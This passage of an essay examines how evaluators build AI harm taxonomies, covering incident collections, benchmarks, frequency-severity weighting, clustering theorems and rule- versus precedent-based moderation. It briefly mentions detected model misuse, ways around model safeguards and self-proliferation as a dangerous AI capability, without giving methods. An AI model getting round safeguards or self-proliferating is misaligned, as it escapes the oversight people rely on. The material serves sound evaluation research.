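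Collections of incidents over-represent harms that journalists find interesting and can trace to an AI system. Developers' own reports cover only the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse it detected and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Every case involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against cyberattacks, so the report has no examples of what attackers would do with them.

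Rowe and colleagues tried to find harms that neither experts nor journalists had noticed. They used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms and to extract short descriptions of the problems, such as "API token leaks". Merging duplicates left 43,000 descriptions. They kept the 20,000 that applied to the most posts, and the model organised these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The resulting taxonomy includes harms that an expert taxonomy from MIT lacks, such as unfair pay algorithms for gig workers and the grief people feel when a company discontinues their AI companion.

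It also has no explicit category for weapons development or the centralisation of power. Rowe and colleagues checked for topics their taxonomy had missed and found posts on them, but too few to justify a category. User frustration, by contrast, applies to 45% of the posts. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public, so even the categories that are common in their posts may not be common elsewhere.

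### Earlier benchmarks

The easiest way to collect examples is to take them from an existing benchmark. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of how to interpret what happens inside a model, took most of its harmful requests from four benchmarks. The researchers adopted the ten categories of one benchmark and had a language model assign requests from the other three to those categories or to "none". This excluded requests that fitted none of the ten. Two categories, expert advice and government decision-making, were so rare in the pool that the researchers added requests from a fifth benchmark to complete them. The final set has 25 requests in each category, so it doesn't reflect how rare those two were in the earlier benchmarks.

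Reuse also keeps old examples in circulation. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and classes the datasets of 96 as stale. AdvBench, one of the four in the pool, has more than 2,600 citations. An old benchmark can't include examples of harms that became possible only after it was finished, such as those from AI agents that act on a user's computer.

### What existing benchmarks cover

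Yu and colleagues classified their 210 benchmarks by whether evaluators are aware of a risk and how well they understand it. They found that 170 test for "known knowns", familiar and well-documented risks such as toxic language. Another 33 test for risks that evaluators expect without knowing what form they will take, such as new ways around a model's safeguards. Five test for problems that researchers in other fields understand but safety evaluators tend to overlook, such as model failures on data unlike the training data. Only two test for risks nobody has foreseen, for example by letting several models interact.

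Of the benchmarks, 186 use test data fixed in advance, and only 72 state which risks they leave out. Solanke found that 165 of 195 benchmarks are in English only, and also concludes that the best-known benchmarks cluster around risks that have long been easy to test.

Yu and colleagues did not record where each benchmark's prompts came from, so we can't tell from their review how many benchmarks rely on logs and how many on policies or invention. They also describe their counts as indicative. After 160 benchmarks they saw no substantively new patterns, so they coded 50 more to confirm this and then stopped. This is a sensible way to find the common types of benchmark, but it can easily miss rare ones. If the benchmarks were coded in random order, a type that made up 1% of the total would have a 60% chance of not appearing among the last 50.

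### Frequency and severity

Dictionary-makers can accept a similar weakness, since few readers will need the rare uses of a word that a dictionary leaves out. Omitting a rare harm from a safety taxonomy is more serious, because that harm may be the one that matters most.

Most benchmarks don't account for how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests, which they take from WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 80.6% of those about sexual content, so its failure rate was about nine times higher for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also more than a hundred times as common, which made the estimated rate of harmful replies about a thousand times higher.

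This is a better guide to what users will encounter, but a designer who used it to choose categories would still give the most space to the most common harms. The table below shows the effect of including severity. The first four frequencies are the WildChat figures. The frequency for biological weapons and all the severity scores are invented for illustration.

| Category | Requests per million | Severity of one request | Frequency × severity | Rank by frequency | Rank by frequency × severity |
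|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59,300 | 1 | 59,300 | 1 | 4 |
| Violence and extremism | 7,900 | 20 | 158,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate and toxicity | 1,400 | 10 | 14,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | 0.1 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 1 |

A designer with room for three categories would choose sexual content, violence and hate by the first ranking, and biological weapons, self-harm and violence by the second. The second list depends heavily on the severity scores. If a request about biological weapons were scored as a hundred times less severe, that category would come last in both rankings.

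The frequencies describe a particular log, but the severity scores require someone to judge how much worse one harm is than another. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Severity also varies within a category. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations by a model might cost a platform with a thousand daily users about $10,000 a year, based on a typical court award of $31,591. But most awards in their data fell between about $345 and $2.9 million. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for amounts with a few very large values, the average award is about thirteen times the typical one. The expected cost would then be well over $100,000 a year, mostly because of a few cases. A designer who collected only typical examples of copyright violation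 would miss most of the cost.

### Harms without examples

Even a very large log may contain no examples of the most severe harms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search Anthropic made after discovering the gap in its safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message from a person and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for biological harm. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

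This does not show that such misuse is too rare to matter. If each chat independently had a one-in-44-million chance of being misuse, a search that missed nothing would have a 5% chance of finding no cases in 133 million chats. At that rate, a billion chats would contain more than 20 cases on average. Contractors may also differ from the people who would seek a biological weapon.

Multiplying frequency by severity doesn't help if the designer takes frequencies from the log, because a harm that never appears there scores zero however severe it is. She has to estimate its frequency in some other way or keep the category regardless. Several taxonomies in Ai2's list include severe harms with no recorded cases. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, for example, names nine dangerous capabilities, including weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. AIR 2024 leaves out frontier safety frameworks,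 which deal specifically with harms nobody has yet caused, because it was meant to collect company rules that could be compared with binding law. The policies it does include may still cover some of the same dangers.

An evaluator can still collect examples for such a category, though not of the harm itself. A red-teamer's request for help with a pathogen belongs in the category even if nobody has used a model to make one, because requests are classified by the harm they could cause. Past events that didn't involve AI can also help. Members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and an evaluator can ask which parts of their work a model would have made easier. She can combine this evidence in a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and by what steps. There may be examples of every step even though nobody has completed the whole sequence.

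A lexicographer recognises a sense because citations show that people have used a word that way. For a harm that has not happened, an evaluator creates a category because of an argument that the harm is possible and bad enough to prepare for, and she looks for these examples afterwards. Her purpose therefore has a larger role in creating the category than a lexicographer's has in recognising a sense. But whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is a question of fact, and if it could not, a category meant to prevent that harm is based on a mistake.

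The argument for including a harm may leave the harm's boundary vague. For example, a threat model may show that help with growing a pathogen is dangerous, but not which laboratory questions count as help. An evaluator can invent borderline cases, but she will probably invent ones her definition already handles, so she should expect to revise the definition when she sees real cases.

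## Grouping the examples into categories

An evaluator who has collected examples must decide which of them belong together. A lexicographer does this by reading and judgment, but evaluators with thousands of prompts often use a program, which requires a measurable distance between every two examples. Jain (2009), in *Data Clustering*, describes cluster analysis as the study of methods for grouping objects by their characteristics or similarity without using category labels. The program's output depends on several decisions people make before it runs, although it can look like a neutral discovery of existing categories because nobody gives the program a list of them.

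### Features, distances and the number of groups

The evaluator first represents each example by its features. She then chooses a distance, a rule for calculating how different two examples are. Finally, she chooses the number of groups or a rule for finding it. The six invented requests below have two features, topic and apparent intent.

| | Request | Topic | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which poison could I put in my husband's tea without him tasting it? | Poison | Harm |
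| 2 | How can I make a poisoning look like a heart attack? | Poison | Harm |
| 3 | How can I tell whether someone has poisoned my dog? | Poison | Protection |
| 4 | Where can I hide a tracker in my ex-wife's car? | Tracking | Harm |
| 5 | How do I find a tracker hidden in my car? | Tracking | Protection |
| 6 | How do I stop my ex-husband seeing where my phone is? | Tracking | Protection |

Suppose that a difference in topic adds 2 to the distance between two requests, and a difference in intent adds 1. Requests 1 and 3 are at distance 1, and requests 1 and 5 are at distance 3. The evaluator wants to split the requests into two groups so that the distances between members of the same group add up to as little as possible. The best solution puts the poison requests (1, 2 and 3) in one group and the tracking requests (4, 5 and 6) in the other, for a total of 4. Grouping by intent, with 1, 2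 and 4 in one group and 3, 5 and 6 in the other, gives a total of 8.

If intent counts double instead, the totals are reversed and the best groups are the harmful requests and the protective ones. With equal weights, both groupings total 4, so the evaluator still has to choose between them. An evaluator who wants to send each request to a suitable expert has reason to weight topic more heavily, since a toxicologist can judge all three poison requests. One who wants to know whether a model can tell attackers from victims has reason to weight intent more heavily.

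The total distance can't determine the number of groups, because it falls as the groups multiply. With four groups (1 and 2, 5 and 6, and the other two requests on their own) it is zero. Researchers therefore often use the silhouette score, which also considers how far apart the groups are. For each example, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The example's score is

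*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the score of the whole grouping is the average over all examples. Scores run from −1 to 1. An example near 1 is much closer to its own group than to any other, one near 0 lies between two groups, and one below 0 is closer to another group than to its own.

When topic counts double, request 1 has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.67 in the grouping by topic, so its score is 0.81. The average over all six requests is 0.73. The four smaller groups score only 0.67, because a request on its own counts as 0 by convention. The silhouette score is therefore higher for two groups. But when intent counts double, the grouping by intent scores 0.73 and the grouping by topic scores 0.33. The score can help choose the number of groups once the weights are fixed, but it can't help choose the weights.

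Evaluators rarely fill in features by hand. They usually use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The model still gives topic some weight relative to intent, but training sets that weight, and the evaluator can't easily read it off the numbers. Requests 4 and 5 share much of their vocabulary, so the model may well place them close together even though one comes from a stalker and the other from someone who fears a stalker.

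### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, proved that counting everything two examples have in common doesn't remove the need to choose weights. He called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

The six requests show how this works. Each is either harmful or protective, and either about poison or about tracking, so there are four possible kinds of request. Each predicate corresponds to the set of kinds it is true of. If we count predicates with the same set as one, there are 2⁴ = 16 in total, one for each possible set. "Is about poison" is one of them, and "is about poison if and only if it aims at harm" is another, true of requests 1, 2, 5 and 6.

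In general, *n* kinds give 2ⁿ predicates. Any two examples of different kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, and each has another 2ⁿ⁻² that are not true of the other. With four kinds, 2ⁿ⁻² is 4. Requests 1 and 3 have the same topic, while requests 1 and 5 differ in both features, but each pair shares four of the twelve predicates that are true of at least one member. By this count, all pairs of requests of different kinds are equally similar, with a similarity of one third.

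Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls this conclusion absurd and asks which assumption to give up. He finds that several ways of excluding unreal properties, such as "is about poison if and only if it aims at harm", still make every pair equally similar. If we count only predicates that are true of something, every pair still comes out at one third. If we count only the finest descriptions, such as "is a harmful request about poison", examples of different kinds have nothing in common and every pair comes out at zero. Blumson argues that an influential theory by the philosopher David Armstrong, which rejects negative and "either-or" properties, also gives every pair zero.

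His own solution is to count shared properties but weight them by "naturalness or importance". How natural a property is is presumably a fact about the world, whereas its importance may depend on who is asking. The theorem therefore supports the claim that similarity needs weights, but not that the weights must come from somebody's purpose.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Even when the distances are fixed, someone has to choose a method for grouping the examples. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have all three of a set of properties that each seem reasonable. Let *d* be the distances between the examples and *f*(*d*) the grouping that method *f* produces from them.

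- Scale invariance: *f*(λ*d*) = *f*(*d*) for every λ > 0. Measuring the distances in inches instead of centimetres does not change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible grouping *C*, there are some distances *d* for which *f*(*d*) = *C*. The method rules out no grouping in advance.
- Consistency: if *d*′ differs from *d* only in that some members of the same group are closer together and some members of different groups are further apart, then *f*(*d*′) = *f*(*d*).

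A short argument shows why the three conflict. Richness requires that the method leave every example in its own group for some set of distances *d*. Consistency requires the same result whenever all the distances are longer than in *d*, since every distance is then a distance between groups. Multiplying any other set of distances by a large enough number makes them all longer than in *d*, so the method then leaves every example on its own. Scale invariance means it must have done so before the multiplication too. The method therefore never groups any examples together, which contradicts richness.

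A method can have any two of the properties. For example, a program that joins close neighbours into chains lacks one property, which depends on its stopping rule. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it lacks richness. If it joins all examples closer than some fixed distance, it lacks scale invariance. If the limit is instead a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, it lacks consistency, because moving one group far away raises the limit and may merge two other groups.

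Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg set up the problem. They object mainly to consistency. In their example, six groups move in a way that consistency allows to form three obvious clumps. The division into six is no worse than before, but the division into three is now better, and a sensible method should switch to it. They therefore propose rules for a measure that scores groupings, instead of rules for a method that produces them. Consistency then requires only that such a move never lowers the score of the original grouping. In this form, all three properties are compatible, and several measures have them.

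However, these measures can favour different groupings. One compares each example's distance to the nearest group centre with its distance to the second nearest, which favours compact groups. Another uses the longest step in the chains that connect members of a group, so long, thin groups can score well if neighbouring members are close together. *Clustering – What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners Are Doing Wrong* (2018) describes points that lie close together along a long line. Keeping them in one group puts the very dissimilar ends together, but cutting the line anywhere separates close neighbours. Requests about dieting could form such a line, running in small steps from asking how many calories are in a sandwich to asking how to hide starvation from one's parents. The chain measure would tend to favour keeping these requests in one group, while the measure based on centres might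 favour splitting them.

Kleinberg's theorem gives only limited support to the claim that categories depend on a purpose. It concerns how a method behaves across all possible distances, so a particular collection of examples may still have a best grouping. If the examples form a few tight clumps that are far apart, most methods will find those clumps. An evaluator needs a reason for giving up one of the three properties, but the reason can be a fact rather than a purpose. A biologist who knows how much genetic difference usually separates two species can set a fixed distance on that basis, and so give up scale invariance.

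### Judging groups by their use

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012) that we can't judge a clustering without knowing why somebody wanted it and what they will do with it. They conclude that researchers should study clustering in the context of its use rather than as a mathematical problem independent of any application. This seems right for the six requests, since we can't say which grouping is better until we know whether the evaluator is looking for experts or testing whether the model recognises attackers.

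But sometimes the purpose is to find out what groups are already there. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) calls this aim "realist" and distinguishes it from "constructive" aims. People with a realist aim want to discover a structure that does not depend on their wishes, as biologists do when they try to tell species apart. If the aim is constructive, people split up data for a practical reason, such as making a database quicker to search, whether or not the groups really differ.

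Hennig adds that realist aims also require decisions. Biologists often define a species by which animals can breed with each other, but they usually have genetic data instead of breeding records, so they must decide what genetic pattern to expect. They must also choose a suitable method. A species can vary a lot in size and be spread over a wide area, so a method that heavily penalises large distances within a group may split it into several groups. The biologists' purpose determines what counts as success, but whether they succeed depends on which animals actually interbreed.

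A real difference may also not show up in the data. Hennig gives the example of a survey of attitudes in which men and women give much the same answers. A program would not find two clusters, even though the distinction between men and women is real. Likewise, two harms with very different effects may be hard to tell apart by the wording of requests.

### The case for real boundaries

A realist can accept that our purpose determines which features we care about and still hold that the facts then determine where the clusters and their boundaries lie. Two bloggers have debated how much choice this leaves, mostly by discussing whales and dolphins.

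In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon has one ministry for *dag*, the creatures of the sea, and another for *behemah*, the beasts of the land. Whales have hair and produce milk, but it makes sense to leave them with the ministry of *dag* because the officials in charge of *behemah* have no boats. Alexander concludes that category boundaries can be useful or unhelpful, but not true or false.

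*Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others*, a comment on his essay, accepts the point about the ministries but adds an example that favours the realist. An old tradition of astronomy counted nine planets: the five visible to the naked eye, the Sun, the Moon, and the two points where the Moon's orbit crosses the Sun's apparent path. This category was useful because astronomers had to predict the positions of all nine, and eclipses happen near the last two. But it was a poor starting point for discovering Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move around the Sun.

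Zack M. Davis replied to Alexander in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He agrees that people can reasonably use different categories when they care about different features. But he argues that a category is useful because it lets people infer features they haven't observed from ones they have, and people don't choose which features occur together. His sequel, *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, applies this to dolphins. Dolphins resemble salmon and sharks, but grouping them with monkeys, squirrels and horses fits many more observations. Someone who knows that dolphins are mammals can infer that they have lungs, warm blood and milk, while someone who knows only that people used to call them fish can infer roughly what they look like and where they live.

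People will sometimes care about different regularities, as one reader of Davis's sequel objected, and this is why Solomon can keep his ministries. It doesn't refute Davis, because a category is still open to criticism whenever people rely on it for an inference that the facts don't support. If Solomon's officials inferred from the word *dag* that whales can breathe underwater, they would be wrong however useful the ministry was. Similarly, an evaluator who tests a model only on phishing emails and reports that it is safe on "fraud" invites her readers to make an unsupported inference about other kinds of fraud.

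The philosopher of science Richard Boyd held that many kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. No single property is essential, and there can be borderline members. Cats resemble each other because they interbreed and have common ancestors, and a cat with three legs is still a cat. Phishing may be a kind in this sense. Phishing messages typically imitate a bank or an employer, demand a quick reply and link to a false login page, because fraudsters copy what works. An evaluator who had never heard of phishing could discover this pattern by reading fraudulent emails. Boyd also thought that kinds are natural relative to the inferences a field needs to make, so even his realism about kinds gives purposes a role.

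The philosopher John Dupré thinks there are many ways to classify living things that reflect real similarities, and that none is uniquely correct. In *Are Whales Fish?*, published in the MIT Press Reader, he observes that the ordinary word "whale" doesn't match the scientific order Cetacea, which includes dolphins and porpoises, animals he would not call whales. He suggests that whales are no longer fish because almost all educated people are now confident that they aren't, which makes the answer depend partly on how people use the word "fish".

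Pluralism like Dupré's suits harm categories better than a single correct list does. A clinic might group suicide with eating disorders because some of its patients struggle with both. An evaluator might separate them because a model would need to withhold different information in each case. Both groupings are based on real facts, and the purpose only determines which facts to use. By contrast, harmful requests that begin with a vowel have nothing else in common that would justify grouping them.

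The realist argument is weaker when the examples vary continuously, as the dieting requests do. There is no gap between them, so an evaluator who needs a boundary must choose where to put it. She must also decide how much a difference in severity should count relative to a difference in subject, and she can't learn that by surveying the requests. But she should check whether the examples have a gap at a boundary before she concludes that the boundary is her own choice.

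### Clusters in benchmark prompts

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, looked for such gaps in the prompts of five safety benchmarks. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, and UMAP reduced each list to two numbers, which gave the prompt a point on a flat map. They then grouped the points with k-means, a common method that starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

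When divided into six groups, the prompts seemed to fall into recognisable subjects. The five most distinct were hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. The silhouette score was 0.470 ± 0.024. Bennion and colleagues conclude that the prompts "naturally" organise into six harm categories.

A single prompt with a silhouette score of 0.47 is, on average, about half as far from the members of its own group as from those of the nearest other group. By a common rule of thumb, scores between 0.26 and 0.50 indicate a weak structure that could be artificial. Points spread evenly over a square have no clusters, but dividing the square into four smaller squares still gives a score of about 0.41.

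The score also measures separation in the flat map, not in the original lists of numbers. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it can distort distances, as Bennion and colleagues acknowledge. They compared two embedding models, two distance measures and two programs for making the map, and tuned the settings for a high silhouette score. From the combinations with similarly high scores, they chose the fastest. This is a reasonable way to get a readable map, but because they selected the map partly for its high score, the score is a poor test of whether the clusters are real. A fairer test would run the same search on artificial data without clusters to see how high the score gets.

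Bennion and colleagues' evidence for six groups is also inconclusive. The silhouette score was highest with six, but the "elbow" method, which looks for the point where adding groups stops making them much more compact, gave five. They chose six partly because the taxonomy of Aegis 2.0, one of the five benchmarks, has 12 core categories, which led them to expect more groups.

The names came from the same taxonomy. For each group, the researchers gave GPT-4 four prompts from near the centre and asked it to choose a label from the Aegis 2.0 list, or "Other" if none applied. It never chose "Other". A program's clusters come without names, as Wilks complained, so the researchers had to name them somehow, but using the Aegis list makes part of the result circular. The program placed the points without using the Aegis labels, so the taxonomy did not directly determine where the groups lie, but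 it limited the names GPT-4 could give them. The familiar names are therefore not independent evidence that the Aegis categories are correct. Four prompts may also be a poor guide to a group of a thousand or more.

The prompts are a less obvious source of circularity, since benchmark designers often write them to fit existing categories. Better evidence would come from people who described each group in their own words without seeing a list of categories. The researchers could also have checked how often prompts with the same original label ended up in the same group.

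Some of the groups may reflect which benchmark the prompts came from. GretelAI prompts dominate the privacy group, and WildGuardMix prompts are concentrated in the self-harm group. Prompts in these two benchmarks are much longer than in the others, with medians above 700 characters compared with 55 to 136, and an embedding model may respond to length and style as well as subject. Bennion and colleagues discuss prompt length as a possible confounder, but they don't report whether the same groups appear when prompts of similar length are compared. If the groups change, the privacy group may partly reflect GretelAI's writing style.

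### Clusters in model outputs

*HarmProfile* provides a similar map of harmful texts that models produced, coloured by its 15 harm categories. Hate, privacy and sexual content each form a tight, well-separated group. Fraud and illicit activity are more spread out and partly overlap with other categories. The researchers suggest that some harms allow more varied material.

This map is circular in a similar way, because the models generated each text to match a particular subcategory label, such as fake news. The tight groups are therefore weak evidence that hate or privacy is a natural category. The overlap is more informative, because fraud and illicit activity did not separate cleanly even though the procedure pushed the categories apart. This suggests that the boundary around each of them is hard to find in the texts, though it may still be useful.

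The taxonomy may also explain why these two categories are so spread out. Fraud includes phishing, market manipulation, academic dishonesty and three other subcategories, and illicit activity covers six subjects from gambling to human trafficking. Hate and privacy have only three subcategories each. A category that combines more subjects will probably cover more of the map, whatever the nature of the harm. The map was also drawn with t-SNE, which is better at showing which texts are neighbours than at preserving distances across the whole map, so the size of a group on the map is uncertain evidence of how varied its texts are.

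The same material can be grouped more finely. The 15 categories contain 57 subcategories, and *HarmProfile* also produced 131 themes by using a program to find topics in the texts and GPT-5.5 to merge them. The themes for malware, for example, follow the stages of an attack. Someone who wants to stop attacks early could use that division, but 131 categories would be too many for someone who wants one figure for each broad type of harm.

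Both maps are based on wording, and similar wording is an unreliable guide to similar harm. The request about poisoning a husband and the one about a poisoned dog might be neighbours on either map. An evaluator who cares about other features could test whether they produce the same groups by reading a sample of requests, recording who would be hurt and what kind of help each person wants, and clustering the sample on those features without an embedding model. If privacy violations form a separate group both times, the boundary is probably not just an effect of vocabulary. If money laundering falls under fraud in one grouping and drug trafficking in the other, she has to decide which features matter for her evaluation.

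## Defining a category by a written rule or by past decisions

Once an evaluator has grouped her examples, she needs a way to decide whether a new request belongs to one of the groups. She can write down what the members of each group have in common and check new requests against that definition. Or she can compare a new request with those she has already classified and give it the label of the ones it most resembles.

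Legal systems differ in a similar way. In civil-law countries such as France, judges work mainly from a written code, while in common-law countries such as England they also follow precedents, the decisions of earlier courts in similar cases. Judges often combine the two methods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an American judge who starts from the rules in statutes or the constitution and then looks for patterns in the precedents. Judges can also use a precedent either as an example to compare with the new case or as the source of a rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that when neither the rules nor the precedents settle a case, the court must balance competing interests. If harm categories have unsettled cases too, the evaluator's purpose probably matters most in those cases, because it determines how she weighs the competing interests.

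### Deciding by precedent

Written rules often leave borderline cases open, and people interpret the rules differently. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, therefore tested a procedure that uses past decisions instead. Software first retrieves past cases whose wording is similar to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or rules it out because it differs from the new case in some critical respect. Lawyers call ruling out a case this way "distinguishing" it. The verdicts in the chosen precedents determine the new verdict.

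The experiments covered three Reddit communities, which decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two demographic groups, which rated the toxicity of posts. In four of the five groups, precedents produced significantly more accurate decisions than written guidelines. The improvement was 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and 21 to 33 points when language models did. In these four groups, the advantage was significant only when the precedents were binding, and not when decision-makers could read them and then reach any verdict they liked.

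Using precedents still requires choosing which features matter. The retrieval software measures similarity with an embedding model, which may rate a stalker's question as similar to a victim's. Whoever compares the two cases must then notice the difference and decide that it is critical.

### ModerationBench

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared rules and examples on posts from the social network Bluesky. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has four subsets of 1,000 posts each:

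- Random posts are a sample of everything people posted between March and December 2025.
- Moderated posts had received a label from Bluesky's moderation service, and come in roughly equal numbers from nine categories, such as porn, threats and rudeness.
- Near-moderated posts had no such label but closely resembled posts that did.
- Safe posts came from the verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets and universities.

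Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third researcher settled the remaining disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.813. They judged 83.7% of the moderated posts unsafe, 34.6% of the near-moderated ones, none of the safe ones, and between 2.4% and 2.7% of the random ones. Bluesky's service had therefore missed about a third of the near-moderated posts, and had probably been too strict with about a sixth of the moderated ones.

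The researchers then gave models the policy in up to three parts. The first was 242 words of short label definitions. The second was the rationale, 1,574 words from Bluesky's community guidelines. The third was 1,198 words of detail on what each label covers and excludes. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet write this part, mostly from the documentation of the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

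Models given only the short definitions flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding details to the definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised their scores by up to 25%. The short definitions may have been too broad. For example, the short definition of "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", which could include someone swearing about a late train, while the detailed one exempts crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group.

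For the other method, the researchers gave models the short definitions and ten past decisions for each label, plus ten safe posts. They chose the ten in three ways. Random examples came from all the posts with that label. Prototypical examples were closest to the average of those posts, as measured by an embedding model. Contextual examples were most similar to the post under review.

The main measure was the F1 score. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged posts that are really unsafe, and recall, *R*, is the share of unsafe posts that the model flags. The score combines them as

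F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and is low if either of them is low. The table gives results on random posts for the full policy and for prototypical examples, which generally worked best.

| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Rules | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Rules | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
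| GPT-5.6 Terra | Rules | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's service | Its own | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the two methods are about equally effective at their best. The random posts are weak evidence for this, because only about 25 of them were unsafe, so a single post changes recall by about four percentage points. The two labellers also initially disagreed about 31 random posts, more than turned out to be unsafe. The moderated posts are weak evidence too, because all three models scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on them with either method, and a system that flagged every post would score 0.91. The near-moderated posts are a better test, since they include several hundred safe and several hundred unsafe posts. On these, Gemini scored 0.83 with rules and 0.84 with examples, Gemma 0.81 and 0.82, and GPT-5.6 Terra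 0.79 and 0.76.

Using examples cost much more than using the full policy, mainly because many of the examples contain images. Running GPT-5.6 Terra on the whole benchmark cost about $63 with the policy and $2,001 with prototypical examples. Gemini cost $41 with the policy and $113 with examples. Examples also slowed Gemma, which the researchers ran on their own computers, from about 49 posts a minute to about 10.

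This result may differ from Chen and Zhang's because the two studies defined a correct answer differently. Chen and Zhang wanted to reproduce the judgments of particular groups, whose norms are often unwritten. Majumdar and colleagues labelled their posts by following Bluesky's written definitions and added their own rules for borderline cases, which favours models given detailed rules. The models given examples did well considering this disadvantage and the fact that their examples were labelled by Bluesky's moderation service, whose verdicts the researchers often rejected.

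### Which examples help

Contextual examples, the past cases most similar to the post being judged, worked worst in ModerationBench. The ten models tested wrongly flagged 13.6% of safe random posts when given prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with contextual ones. Much of the increase came from the label "rude", which models wrongly applied 523 times with prototypical examples and 1,247 times with contextual ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that several models were matching superficial words or images.

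The safe examples probably contributed, because they all came from the accounts of organisations, which rarely swear. When someone swore harmlessly, the software would find ten posts with similar language that Bluesky had labelled rude, but the closest safe posts might be press releases. The model had no example of a crude but acceptable post to compare it with.

Similar cases were much more helpful in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which used images that people had labelled as violating or not violating one of 11 policies. For each of these images, a model wrote a caption, a verdict and a reason. If the verdict was wrong, the model criticised and revised its caption, then tried again. The system kept only cases with correct verdicts, together with the policy that applied. For each new image, the system retrieved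 the most relevant precedent and added that precedent's policy and reason to the prompt.

With 16 stored images per policy, this raised the F1 score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 0.726, compared with 0.584 for a prompt containing all 11 policies. When the model applied only one policy at a time, the improvement was smaller, from 0.712 to 0.771, so more than half of the benefit seems to come from finding the relevant policy rather than from placing its boundary more accurately. The effect also varied by policy, with the score for health-related images rising from 0.273 to 0.743 and the score for sexual images falling slightly, from 0.787 to 0.768. Without the stored images, the model may already have classified sexual images much as the policy does, but health-related images quite differently.

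Precedents also helped when a category was new. The researchers trained a smaller model on ten of the eleven categories and then gave it 16 images from the one left out. The F1 score, averaged over all 11 choices of the left-out category, was 0.659, compared with about 0.5 for models trained without precedents.

Two differences may explain why similar cases helped here and not in ModerationBench. The stored images for each policy could include harmless ones, so the nearest precedent might be harmful or harmless. The best version of the system also used a precedent only if it was similar enough to the new image, which is a crude form of distinguishing cases. In a test with the smaller model, always using the closest caption raised the F1 score by 0.112, while adding the similarity threshold raised it by 0.170.

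These precedents are not a pure alternative to rules, since each includes a policy and a reason for the decision along with the case itself. Leaving out either the policy or the reason reduced the smaller model's score by about 0.02.

### A guard model trained on other categories

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a model's training examples are also a kind of precedent. They may still influence its verdicts after it receives a new rule. Majumdar and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 4, a guard model that Meta trained on its own harm taxonomy. On random posts it had an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is based on. It also flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. When the researchers replaced Meta's taxonomy with Bluesky's policy, its score on random posts rose only to 0.24, and it still missed many rude and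 graphic posts that the policy explicitly covered.

The other taxonomy is probably not the whole explanation. Meta trained Llama Guard to judge prompts and model replies, not social media posts. Shieldstral, a guard model designed to apply any policy it receives, scored 0.13 on random posts and flagged a third of them. Still, the Llama Guard result suggests that an evaluator can't assume a guard model applies her categories just because she put them in its prompt.

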